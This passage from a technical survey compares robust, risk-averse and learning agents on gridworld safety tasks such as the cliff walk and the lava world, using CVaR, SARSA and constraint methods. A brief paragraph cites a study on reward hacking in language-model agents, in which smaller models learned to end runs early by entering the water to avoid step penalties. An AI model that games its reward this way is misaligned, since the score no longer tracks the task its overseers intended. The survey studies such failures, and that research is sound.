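These exact solutions are good evidence that the mechanism is real, because neither learning error nor a lucky run can explain why the two planners choose differently. The difference must come from what they optimise. But the size of the gap depends on the experimenter's choice of uncertainty set. With a radius of 0.0001 instead of 0.4, the worst-case chance of slipping over the edge in Wang and colleagues' grid would be 4.3% instead of 31%, and the two policies might well be the same.

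Evaluating both plans over the whole set is more informative than comparing them only at its worst point, where the robust plan is clearly better in both examples below. On the cliff grid, the detour is better than the edge path for slip probabilities between 0.0021 and 0.01, which is 79% of the range. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average cost is 17.5 for the edge path and 15 for the detour. In Buffet and Aberdeen's small problem, the robust policy is better over only 40% of the range, and its average advantage is slight.

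*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) compares standard and robust agents in a problem with five states and three moves per run. The agents train in one environment, then run in versions that differ from it by increasing amounts. The standard agent's return drops sharply as the difference grows. Once the difference exceeds 0.6 on the experiment's scale, all the robust agents do better than the standard one. The agents learned their policies instead of computing them from a known model, so the crossover point may partly reflect errors in learning.

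Solving more grids can't show how often the real world lies beyond such a crossover point. Of these studies, the one on aircraft comes closest to giving evidence. Nilim and colleagues report that storm forecasts at the time had a detection rate of 28% and a false alarm rate of 75%, while the US aviation authority wanted at least 80% detection and at most 20% false alarms. The nominal model was therefore likely to be wrong, which is what a robust plan is meant to protect against. But forecasts that poor also cast doubt on the uncertainty set. A 95% confidence set allows for the limited number of past observations, but not for storms that behave differently from those in the records. If the true chance of a storm forming were 0.5, it would lie outside the set, and the robust plan's delay could exceed its calculated worst case.

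## Risk-averse planning and tests on altered maps

A planner can also find the detour without an uncertainty set. A *risk-averse* planner uses a single model, like a standard planner, but gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. When researchers moved the obstacles after planning, the risk-averse plans hit far fewer of them than standard plans did.

### The average over the worst runs

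Much of this work uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst given fraction of outcomes. For a random cost $Z$ and a fraction $\alpha$, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, define it as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_w \Bigl\{\, w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(Z - w,\, 0)\bigr] \Bigr\}$$

The best $w$ is the cost that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes from the rest, and the other term is the average amount by which the costs in that fraction exceed $w$. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary expected cost. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, CVaR approaches the highest possible cost.

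On the cliff grid with $p = 0.001$, about 1% of runs along the edge end in a fall and cost 106.5 on average, while the others cost 13. The worst 5% of runs therefore consists of the 1% that fall and 4% that don't, and its average cost, the CVaR, is 31.6. The detour costs 15 on every run, so its CVaR is always 15.

| Runs included in the average | Edge path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.9 | 15 |
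| Worst 50% | 14.9 | 15 |
| Worst 20% | 17.7 | 15 |
| Worst 5% | 31.6 | 15 |
| Worst 1% | 106.1 | 15 |

The planner switches to the detour once the fraction is below about 47%, so mild risk aversion is enough. At the 5% level, the break-even slip probability falls from 0.0021 to about 0.00011. CVaR also distinguishes between the two plans in the first section, which both had an expected cost of 20. Over the worst 5% of runs, the plan that always takes 20 moves still costs 20, and the plan that sometimes goes off the cliff costs 100.

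### A budget for the whole run

Chow and colleagues prove that minimising CVaR is also a form of robust planning. Suppose nature may multiply each transition probability by a factor of its choice, and may choose differently at every move. Along any run, the product of these factors must not exceed a budget $\eta$. The highest expected cost that nature can then cause is exactly the CVaR of the total cost $C$ in the original model:

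$$\max_{\text{factors within budget } \eta} \mathbb{E}[C] = \text{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(C)$$

The proof combines the factors along each run into a single factor between 0 and $\eta$. Nature does the most harm by giving the full factor $\eta$ to the worst runs until their new probabilities add up to 1, and giving 0 to all others. This leaves only the worst $1/\eta$ of the original runs.

For the worst 5%, the budget is 20. On the edge path, nature makes every fall 20 times as likely, which raises the chance of a fall from 1.0% to 19.9% and the expected cost to 31.6. The result is also a guarantee against model shift. If the real slip probability is 0.02 instead of 0.001, no run is more than 20 times as likely as the model predicts, so the expected cost of the edge path can't exceed 31.6. (It is 30.1.)

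Grand-Clément derives the same equivalence for a fixed policy but points out that the resulting robust problem isn't easy to solve. Nature's choice at one move depends on how much of the budget it has already used, so the uncertainty set isn't rectangular and ordinary robust value iteration doesn't apply.

### Risk applied at every move

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, had already found a link that does involve a rectangular set. Instead of applying CVaR once to the total cost, the planner applies it afresh at each move, to the cost of that move plus the value of the next cell. Osogami proves that this is equivalent to a robust problem in which nature may choose any next-state distribution $p$ with

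$$p(s' \mid s,a) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\, p_0(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{for every } s'$$

where $p_0$ is the nominal distribution. At $\alpha = 0.05$, nature can multiply any probability by up to 20 at every move, with no limit for the run as a whole. Chow and colleagues call this very conservative, because the worst can happen at each step.

Suppose a route has ten moves, and each has a 5% chance of hitting a puddle that adds 10 to the cost. In the worst 5% of runs, the agent hits 2.25 puddles on average, so the CVaR of the total extra cost is 22.5. If the planner applies CVaR at every move, nature can raise each 5% chance to certainty. The agent then hits all ten puddles, for an extra cost of 100. In the original model, this happens about once in 10 trillion runs. If nature had a single budget of 20 for the whole run, it could make that outcome at most 20 times as likely.

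The cliff grid is an exception. CVaR at 5% applied at every move allows a slip probability of 2% beside the cliff and gives the edge path a cost of 30.1, slightly less than the 31.6 for CVaR of the total cost. A fall ends the run, so there are no repeated mishaps for a whole-run budget to limit. Under the whole-run rule, nature also has more budget left after each safe move that it made less likely, so it can raise the slip probability from 2% on the first exposed move to 2.4% on the tenth. The whole-run version is therefore less cautious when costs accumulate over many mishaps, but not necessarily when a single mishap is fatal.

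Grand-Clément describes another oddity of applying risk at every move: the result can depend on when the agent learns about a cost, and not only on how likely each total is. If a single draw before the first move settled which of the ten puddles the agent would hit, the total cost would have the same distribution, but the calculated risk would fall from 100 to 22.5. Under fairly general assumptions, the only measures without this problem are the entropic risk measure and its limiting cases, the expected cost and the highest possible cost. The entropic measure is

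$$\frac{1}{\theta} \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\theta C}\bigr]$$

It also has a robust counterpart, in which an adversary may choose any model that rules out every event the nominal model rules out, subject to a penalty of $1/\theta$ times the chosen model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the nominal one. On the cliff grid at $p = 0.001$, the planner takes the detour when $\theta$ is above about 0.015.

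### A version of value iteration for CVaR, and its flaw

To minimise the CVaR of the total cost, Chow and colleagues add the current risk level to the state. If the level starts at 0.05 and nature makes an outcome 20 times as likely, the level after that outcome is 1, and the planner minimises ordinary expected cost for the rest of the run. If nature makes an outcome less likely, the level after it falls, which lets nature increase later probabilities by a larger factor. The level can be any number between 0 and 1, so the algorithm stores values for a limited number of levels and interpolates between them.

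Chow and colleagues believed this gives the optimal policy, apart from interpolation error. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) disproves this with a small counterexample. In it, the algorithm calculates a CVaR of 100 for the return of its chosen actions, whose true CVaR is 0, and does not choose a better action that is available.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to how the algorithm evaluates policies. The calculated value is correct only if the risk levels assigned along different runs satisfy a set of consistency constraints, and for some policies no assignment satisfies all of them. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level, and recommend computing a separate policy for each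 level of interest.

Because of the flaw, a plan from the 2015 algorithm may not have the lowest possible CVaR. The results of simulating such a plan are still valid, because they measure what the plan did. The flaw also doesn't affect the equivalence between CVaR and the budgeted worst case, which holds for any given policy.

### Obstacles that move after planning

Chow and colleagues tested their algorithm on a 64-by-53-cell map with 80 obstacles. Each move has a 5% chance of going to a random neighbouring cell. A move costs 1, hitting an obstacle costs 40 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.95. They computed one plan that minimises expected cost and one that minimises CVaR over the worst 11% of runs. Computing the CVaR plan took about two hours.

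Both plans used the original map. The researchers then made 20 altered maps by moving each obstacle, with probability 0.5, to a neighbouring cell in a random direction. They ran each plan 20 times on each altered map.

| Plan | Failures in 400 runs | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | over 120 | 18.137 |
| CVaR, worst 11% | 5 | 18.878 |

The risk-averse plan's cost is only 4% higher than the standard plan's, but its route is roughly a fifth longer. The start and the destination are 48 cells apart, so a cost of 18 must be a discounted total. Undoing the discount gives about 46 moves for the standard plan and 56 for the risk-averse one. These figures are approximate, since the standard plan can't reach the destination in fewer than 48 moves.

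Even so, the risk-averse plan was probably better on the altered maps by the standard planner's criterion. A crash halfway along the route has a discounted cost of about 26, including the moves before it. With failures counted at that cost, the average is about 20.5 for the standard plan and 19.0 for the risk-averse plan.

Both planners accounted for slips with the same model, so the difference comes from how they weighed the outcomes. The 400 runs are less informative than 400 independent trials because they share 20 maps, and one badly placed obstacle can ruin all 20 runs on a map. The published failure counts cover only the altered maps, so we can't separate the crashes that displaced obstacles caused from those that ordinary slips would have caused anyway.

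The equivalence theorem doesn't explain the result either. When an obstacle moves into a cell that was free on the original map, the agent can crash where the model gave a crash zero probability, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The more likely explanation is that the risk-averse planner kept the agent away from obstacles in case it slipped, and this margin also protected it when the obstacles moved, since they moved by only one cell. The empty row on the cliff grid similarly protected against a danger other than the one the planner left it for.

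*Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) reports a similar test, with CVaR applied at every move. Obstacles fill a quarter of each map, and a few single-cell obstacles each have a 30% chance of moving to a neighbouring cell after planning. A move succeeds with probability 0.7. The table gives the share of 100 runs with a collision:

| Grid | Obstacles that may move | Expected cost | CVaR, worst 70% |
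|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 3 | 11% | 8% |
| 15 × 15 | 6 | 23% | 18% |
| 20 × 20 | 9 | 33% | 19% |
| 30 × 30 | 12 | 41% | 32% |

With only 100 runs, a difference as small as 11% versus 8% could be due to chance. Stronger risk aversion has a clearer effect. Plans made for the worst 20% of outcomes collided in 3% of runs on the smallest grid and 5% on the next, compared with 11% and 23% for the standard plans. The standard planner's failure rate varies a lot with the map. In *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019), a nearly risk-neutral plan failed in 43 of 100 altered scenarios on a 10-by-10 grid with 15 obstacles.

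### Paying for safety when the model is right

On an unaltered map, the standard plan already has the lowest expected cost, so risk aversion can't lower it. Cubuktepe and Topcu (2018), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures*, show how large the difference in expected cost can be. Their grid has 50 by 50 cells, 300 of them obstacles, and a crash costs 50. They mention no change to the map between planning and testing.

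The risk-averse plan is based on a measure from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people judge gambles. The measure replaces each probability $p$ with the weight $e^{-0.5(-\ln p)^{0.9}}$, which turns a probability of 0.001 into about 0.058. In 500 runs, the standard plan crashed 41 times and the risk-averse plan 6 times. Successful runs had an average cost of 38.137 with the standard plan and 57.638 with the risk-averse plan.

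| Study | Failure rate, standard plan | Failure rate, risk-averse plan | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | over 30% | 1.25% | about 10 moves (20%) |
| Cubuktepe and Topcu | 8.2% | 1.2% | 19.5 moves (51%) |

The two risk-averse plans failed about equally often, but Cubuktepe and Topcu's took about 2.8 extra moves for each percentage point by which it reduced the failure rate, compared with about a third of a move in Chow and colleagues' test. At the higher rate, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 310 in total, not 50, before the longer route had the lower average cost.

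Several differences could contribute to this. Obstacles cover 12% of Cubuktepe and Topcu's map but only 2.4% of Chow and colleagues', so detours around them may be longer. The risk measures also differ. In Cubuktepe and Topcu's test, the standard planner's model was also correct, so there were fewer crashes to prevent.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Expectations*, describe a case where safety required no trade-off. They use second-order stochastic dominance, which ranks one plan above another only if its CVaR is at least as good at every fraction, from the worst runs to the average over all runs. On the cliff grid at $p = 0.001$, neither path dominates, because the edge path is better on average and the detour is better over the worst 5% of runs. The detour dominates once $p$ reaches the break-even point of 0.0021.

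Cen and colleagues tested the dominance method on a version of Cliff Walking in which reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, falling gives −1, and either one ends the run. The agent learns its policy by trial and error. With the dominance method, its policy had an average return of 0.484. With a standard learning method, the average was 0.479 and the agent fell more often. But they had chosen the noise and the discount factor to make the risky and safe routes about equally good on average. The result shows that considering the whole distribution of returns can lead an agent to the safer route when the averages are nearly equal. It does not show that an agent can usually choose safety without lowering its average return.

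### Risk as the chance of entering an error state

All of these measures need a numerical penalty for a crash. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object to setting one in some applications. For a chemical plant, the return can represent the yield, but they think it seems inappropriate to include an explosion in the same number when human lives are at stake. They define a policy's risk as the probability that it ever enters an error state, and look for the policy with the highest value among those whose risk is at most a chosen limit $\omega$.

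A planner can calculate this risk the way it calculates a value. It assigns 1 to entering an error state and 0 to everything else, and the expected undiscounted total is the probability of an error. On the cliff grid at $p = 0.001$, the edge path has a risk of 1.0% and the detour has none. A risk limit of 2% permits the edge path and a limit of 0.5% rules it out, whatever the penalty for a fall.

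Geibel and Wysotzki's test grid has 6 by 6 cells, with 11 error cells along two sides. One goal is next to the error cells and the other is in the opposite corner. A move goes in a wrong direction with probability 0.21, reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The limit on risk is 0.13.

| Policy | Average value | Cells with risk above 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk | 0.442 | 11 |
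| Maximum value | 0.46 | 13 |

The 11 cells in the first row are the error cells, so the minimum-risk policy keeps every other starting cell within the limit. The maximum-value policy exceeds the limit from two more cells, where it sends the agent toward the nearby goal. The minimum-risk policy achieves about 4% less value. The paper's algorithm finds a policy between these two by starting from minimum risk and gradually giving more weight to value, until some cell's risk would exceed the limit.

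They also found that variance, another common measure of risk, doesn't identify the danger here. A policy that runs into the error cells as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that reaches the goals as fast as possible, because its results are just as predictable.

Whether a plan meets a risk limit still depends on the model used to check it. On the cliff grid, the edge path meets a 2% limit when the planner assumes a slip probability of 0.001, but if the real probability is 0.01, the agent falls on 9.6% of runs.

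### Where risk aversion and robustness part

Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures*, identify further cases in which the robust and risk-averse problems coincide. The two approaches still answer different questions. Risk aversion is about how much a bad outcome matters when its probability is known, and robustness is about what to do when the probability isn't known. On the cliff grid, each can recommend the detour where the other recommends the edge:

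| What the engineer knows | Standard planner | CVaR, worst 5% | Robust planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slip probability is exactly 0.001 | edge path | detour | edge path |
| 50 test moves per cell showed no slips | edge path | edge path | detour |

In the first row, the robust planner has no uncertainty to guard against, so it minimises expected cost like the standard planner. The risk-averse planner avoids the edge because runs with a fall, though rare, are among the worst 5%.

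In the second row, the nominal slip probability is 0. CVaR gives the edge path a cost of 13 at every level, because a risk-averse planner can only change the weight of events that its model considers possible. The robust planner here uses the likelihood set described earlier, which still allows a slip probability of 0.038 after 50 clean moves. (A robust planner with the other form of Kullback–Leibler set would also stay on the edge.)

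The robust planner returns to the edge once enough test moves confirm a slip rate of 0.001. A risk-averse planner in the same situation keeps taking the detour however much data it has, because the fraction in CVaR is set by preference. CVaR's protection against model error therefore isn't matched to the size of the error. At the 5% level, it covers slip probabilities of up to 20 times the estimate, whether the estimate comes from a hundred moves or a million.

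Recent work combines the two approaches. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the transition probabilities as random. It applies one risk measure to the chance events within a model and another to the uncertainty about which model is right, so a user can choose how cautious to be about each separately. *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* (2026) studies robust risk measures, which take the highest value of a risk measure over an uncertainty set.

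On the cliff grid, allowing for slip probabilities of up to 0.01 raises the edge path's CVaR over the worst 5% of runs from 31.6 to 109. At a slip probability of 0.01, more than 5% of runs end in a fall, so the worst 5% are all falls.

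## Agents that learn by trial and error

Every planner so far has started with a model of the grid. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a policy without a model by moving around, receiving penalties and keeping track of which moves worked out well. Like the planners, some learning agents end up on the edge path and others on a detour, but the reason is different. A learning agent has to try some moves at random, and a random move beside a cliff can end in a fall.

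### Q-learning and SARSA on the cliff

Q-learning and SARSA are two of the simplest learning methods. Both keep a table $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total cost of taking action $a$ in cell $s$ and carrying on from there. After each move, the agent corrects one entry. Suppose it takes action $a$ in cell $s$, pays a cost $c$, lands in cell $s'$ and then takes action $a'$. The Q-learning update is

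$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,c + \gamma \min_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

and the SARSA update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,c + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. Q-learning calculates this estimate as if the agent will make the best available move from $s'$, while SARSA uses the move the agent actually makes, which may be random. SARSA's name lists what its rule uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

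In the standard comparison, the agent explores at a rate of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the lowest estimated cost, and otherwise it picks one of the four actions at random. Each move above the cliff therefore has a 0.025 probability of taking it over the edge, about 12 times the break-even slip probability.

Suppose the agent moves right along the edge into a cell that is six moves from the goal. Its estimates there are 6 for moving right, 8 for moving up or left, and 100 for stepping off. Q-learning always computes 1 + 6 = 7 for the move into this cell. SARSA computes 7 on 92.5% of visits, 9 on 5% and 101 on 2.5%, which averages 9.45. SARSA therefore adds about 2.5 for each cell along the edge, and later updates carry this extra amount back towards the start. Moving up a row adds only two moves in total, so SARSA's estimate for that route is lower when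 the cliff is long.

On the usual cliff grid, Q-learning learns correct values for the edge path, while SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning does worse during training because its random moves keep taking it over the edge. In the worked example at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an agent that follows the edge path falls in about a quarter of its runs. Its average total penalty is between 35 and 40, depending on what it does after a random step up. An agent that follows the detour falls in about 3.5% of runs, and its average total penalty is about 20. Most of those falls happen on the first move, because the start is next to a cliff cell.

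### Caution about the agent's own mistakes

SARSA looks for the policy with the highest average return in a world where the agent makes one move in ten at random, rather than planning for the worst case. Standard value iteration does much the same when its model includes noise, though here the noise comes from the agent instead of the floor. SARSA and Q-learning both account for a slippery floor if they train on one, because a slip changes where the agent lands. If 1% of moves beside the cliff ended in a fall during training, Q-learning would also learn to stay away from the edge.

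SARSA's caution therefore fades as exploration ends. In the worked example, the edge path becomes the better route again once $\varepsilon$ drops below about 0.009. If the agent gradually stops exploring, both methods therefore end up on the edge. If the floor is then more slippery than it was in training, a SARSA agent is no safer than a nominal planner.

An agent that stops learning while $\varepsilon$ is still 0.1 keeps the detour, which protects it against real slips. But this protection is a by-product of the exploration rate, which engineers usually choose to make learning work well. It isn't based on any evidence about the floor.

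Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a test in which the only difficulty is the agent's own random exploration. Reaching a gold coin worth 50 ends the run. The agent can pick up a flask of whisky worth 5 on the way, but drinking it raises the exploration rate to 0.9, so the agent then moves mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the gold. They tested Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. Rainbow drank the whisky because its update values the position after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. When they replaced that update with SARSA's, the same system learned to avoid the flask.

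### A version of SARSA that avoids unpredictable moves

Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, add an explicit measure of risk to SARSA. In each cell, their method turns the current estimates for the actions into one probability distribution and the new target values into another. It then uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving probability from one distribution to another at the lowest cost, to see how much each action contributes to the mismatch. An action whose estimate needs a lot of correction gets a high risk score $U(s,a)$, and the agent chooses the action with the highest $Q(s,a) - \beta\,U(s,a)$. (This study uses rewards, so a high $Q$ is good.)

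The test environment was a cliff with a trap region, where the agent moves down whatever action it chooses and eventually falls off. Each move gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −49 and reaching the goal gives 101.

| Grid | Measure | SARSA | Q-learning | Risk-averse SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 7, low uncertainty | Average return | 72.5 | 74.6 | 88.0 |
| | Failures | 72.7 | 61.5 | 21.7 |
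| 10 × 7, high uncertainty | Average return | 69.8 | 84.3 | 89.5 |
| | Failures | 196.9 | 77.6 | 30.1 |
| 30 × 21, high uncertainty | Average return | −177.1 | 42.1 | 55.6 |
| | Failures | 523.6 | 362.7 | 196.5 |

On the first grid, the new method has 70% fewer failures than SARSA and 65% fewer than Q-learning. (Shahrooei and Baheri report reductions of 35% and 30%, which don't match their own table.) Plain SARSA fails more often than Q-learning on all three grids, the reverse of what the textbook cliff example suggests. On the largest grid, SARSA's average return is lower than the return from falling immediately, so it must spend many moves wandering. SARSA takes its own random moves into account, but that evidently doesn't guarantee a safe route when the agent hasn't learned a good route at all.

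The risk score measures how unsettled an estimate is, not how dangerous the action is. If an action always ends in a fall, its estimate soon settles and its risk score should drop, so only the low $Q$ value keeps the agent from choosing it. Geibel and Wysotzki found a similar problem with variance. The agents trained and were scored on the same grid, so the results show safer learning but not protection against model shift.

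### Learning a policy for the worst model

Some learners do aim at the worst case. The Q-learning run of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, kept away from the cliff because it gave extra weight to bad outcomes among the next states it drew from a simulator. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for a simulator that the learner can query at will. Its agent learns by acting in the nominal environment and estimates the worst case from what it observes. On a 5-by-5 grid where moves succeed with probability 0.9 in training, the robust learner collected more reward than the standard one when the researchers perturbed the transitions by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The grid has walls but no hazards, so this early test provides little evidence about catastrophes.

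*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* uses a task more like the cliff example. On its grid of 4 rows and 6 columns, the target gives a reward of 1, an obstacle gives −1 and sends the agent back to the start, and any other move gives −0.1. A second score counts collisions with obstacles and the boundary, and its expected discounted total must stay below 0.2. Every move succeeds in training, but the agent slips on one move in five in the test. Over a million training steps, the robust method learned the longer, safer path and the non-robust method learned the shortest one. The experiments used three random seeds.

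The limit on collisions seems to have been essential. The uncertainty set here contains every distribution within Euclidean distance $\beta$ of the nominal one. For such sets, the worst case lowers the value of every move in every cell by the same amount, $\gamma\beta\kappa$, where $\kappa$ measures how widely values differ between cells. As with the contamination set, a uniform penalty can't make a longer route look better. But the robust method also applies the penalty to the collision score, where its size depends on the policy. If a policy often collides from some cells and rarely from others, $\kappa$ is large and the policy breaks the limit sooner.

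That probably explains the safer path, but it also means the learner's caution depends partly on its own random moves, as in SARSA. In the training world, a policy that took the shortest path from every cell and made no random moves would never collide, so its collision score and the penalty would both be 0 everywhere.

### Danger as a limit instead of a penalty

With a limit on collisions, as with Geibel and Wysotzki's limit on risk, nobody has to decide how many moves a fall should count as, but whether a policy meets the limit still depends on the model.

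An agent will also take as much risk as a limit allows if that saves moves. On the cliff grid, suppose the chance of a fall has to stay within 2.5% for every slip probability up to 0.01. The edge path's worst-case chance of a fall is 9.6%, so the acceptable policy with the fewest moves on average chooses that path at random on about 26% of runs and takes the detour on the rest. When the agent never slips, this saves an average of about half a move per run compared with always taking the detour. This may surprise an engineer who assumed the agent would normally stay well below 2.5%.

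When the model is known and mild conditions hold, some penalty gives the same optimal value as the limit. This property is called *strong duality*, and many algorithms rely on it by searching for that penalty. The study proves that strong duality can fail when the model is uncertain.

The counterexample has two states. The agent earns the main reward in the first and a safety reward in the second, and it must earn a minimum amount of the safety reward. One action keeps the agent in the first state. The other moves it to the second with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and it returns after one step. The main reward is lowest when this probability is 0.75, while the safety reward is lowest when it is 0.25. The robust problem uses both worst cases at once, although no single model could produce both. As a result, the amount of main reward the agent gives up for each unit of safety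 reward varies with the policy, so no single penalty can reproduce this trade-off.

The study's numerical example is faulty because it requires a safety reward of 1, when no policy can guarantee more than 0.22. The theorem still holds. If the required safety reward is 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.5$, the best policy that meets the requirement guarantees a main reward of 1.727, but the search for a penalty gives 1.755, which no such policy can guarantee.

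When a policy breaks a limit, the study's own algorithm therefore improves the score that the limit applies to, instead of searching for a penalty. When the policy meets every limit, the algorithm improves the main reward. It also stores the best acceptable policy found so far. The study also tested the algorithm on a simulated running robot from Robust Gymnasium, a 2025 collection of tests for robust learning. A robust learner that didn't account for the energy limit ran best but broke the limit. Among the methods that met the limit, the new algorithm scored higher than one that searches for a penalty.

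### When the lava moves

In another test, Leike and colleagues change the map instead of using a slippery floor to change what moves do. In their lava world, the agent has to get past a lake of lava with a bridge across it to reach the goal. It trains on a single map and is then tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower.

Rainbow and A2C, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, each trained for a million steps. On the test maps, Rainbow had an average return of −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole run. These 2017 systems are old. The averages also leave out the worst quarter of the training runs, so the full results were probably worse.

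Both agents could see the whole map at every step, including the lava's new position. A planner that ran value iteration again on the new map would have found the bridge. The agents hadn't learned to use what they saw, which is reasonable to expect because the lava had always been in the same place before.

Leike and colleagues distinguish two kinds of solution. An agent can look where the lava is and steer around it, or it can follow a fixed route that stays as far as possible from the lava on the training map. They consider both important, since the first lets the agent respond to changes and the second protects it from changes it can't observe in time.

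Adapting works when the agent can see the shift before it does harm. The agent can see from the start that a bridge has moved, but it can't see a slip probability. On the cliff grid, the first slip beside the cliff is fatal, so the agent has no chance to adapt and needs the detour. However, an agent on a fixed route can't respond even to a change it can see, as in the earlier example of a hole that opens in the detour.

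### Learning from a few maps

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested whether an agent learns what lava is by training on more maps. Each map is a 5-by-5 grid with one lava cell and one goal. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering the lava and 0 if the run takes 50 moves. Moves work the same way on every map, so only the layout changes.

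Kenton and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN), a simpler relative of Rainbow, as their baseline. After training on 1,000 maps, it still walked into lava on some new ones. There are 13,800 ways to place an agent, a lava cell and a goal on 25 cells, so 1,000 maps are about 7% of the possible layouts. That is still a lot of training for a problem that value iteration solves exactly in a few sweeps. The researchers mention earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly in similar grids after training on 10,000 maps.

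Two changes reduced the number of catastrophes. The first was to train nine networks separately and average their estimates, since the other eight often don't repeat one network's mistake about a particular cell. The second was to add a *blocker*, a separate network that predicts whether an action will lead into lava. If the blocker blocks the agent's first choice, the agent tries its second, and so on, and the run ends if every action is blocked. The blocker made the agent safer, but with more than 100 training maps it also left more maps unsolved than the plain DQN, possibly because it blocked safe moves too.

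Similar averaging didn't significantly help in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. In the grid, the fatal move comes one step before the lava. In the game, the agent commits itself when it jumps, a few steps before it lands. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this delay explains the difference. But disagreement among five agents trained separately on only ten levels did help predict a fall one step ahead, which could be enough to call for human help.

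Recent systems do better on the lava world. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on language models trained by reinforcement learning on the tasks from Leike and colleagues' suite, and describes the lava world as the clearest success among its robustness tasks. The models scored very badly before training, but afterwards their performance on validation maps closely followed their performance in training.

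The same models had trouble with a task that looks simpler, in which a robot has to cross an island without entering the water. The smaller models learned to head for the water. Reaching the goal or entering the water ends the run, and each further move carries a penalty of 1, so entering the water early scored better than wandering without finding the goal. A planner likewise steps off the cliff at once when the penalty for a fall is too low, but these models did it because they hadn't yet found the better alternative. With a model of 14 billion parameters, one training run reached a nearly perfect score of about 45, but other runs didn't.

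Such failures are easier to diagnose when a test changes one thing at a time. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests three standard learners this way in a grid with obstacles. One shift moves the agent's starting position from the bottom of the grid to the right-hand side. Another makes the obstacles move one cell at every step. A third changes the rewards so that hitting an obstacle is penalized as much as ten moves instead of 100,000. An agent that keeps its distance from obstacles is well prepared for only some of these shifts. After the change in rewards, for instance, a long detour may no longer be worthwhile.

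### Training across many models

In *domain randomisation*, the simulator draws a new model at random at the start of each run, perhaps with a different slip probability or map, and the agent learns one policy for all of them. This doesn't require solving an inner problem and works with almost any learning method. Leike and colleagues point out that it also makes their lava world an easier test, because an agent trained on many variants no longer has to cope with anything really new.

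Unlike a robust planner, the agent minimises its average cost over the sampled models. On the cliff grid, suppose the simulator draws the slip probability beside the cliff uniformly from a range that starts at 0, and the agent learns the best fixed route. A robust planner plans for the highest slip probability in that range. The detour has a cost of 15 whatever the slip probability.

| Range of slip probabilities | Edge path, average cost | Edge path, worst-case cost | Route after randomised training | Robust route |
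|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.002 | 13.9 | 14.9 | edge path | edge path |
| 0 to 0.004 | 14.8 | 16.7 | edge path | detour |
| 0 to 0.01 | 17.5 | 21.9 | detour | detour |

An agent trained on randomly drawn models switches to the detour when the top of the range reaches about 0.0043, roughly twice the robust planner's threshold of 0.0021. An engineer can make the agent more cautious by widening the range or by drawing dangerous models more often, though the second option requires deciding how often to draw them.

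Sampling also misses rare models. If one model in 10,000 has a hole in the detour, 1,000 random draws will leave it out about 90% of the time. Even if the model is drawn, it has little influence on the average. A robust planner whose uncertainty set includes that model gives it full weight, which may be too much.

An agent with memory can benefit more from randomised training because it can learn to recognise which model it is in. This helps if the agent can gather the evidence safely. For example, an agent that slips a few times on a safe part of the floor could conclude that it should stay away from the edge.

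Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, first train an agent in a range of environments where failures do no harm, such as simulators. The agent learns a model of how the world moves and which states are catastrophic, including the model's uncertainty about both. In a new environment where failures matter, it plans with this model to avoid actions that could end in catastrophe while it adapts. In tests that included driving a car and moving objects with a robot, it had fewer failures and higher rewards than other adaptation methods.

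## What robustness costs and how the cost can be lowered

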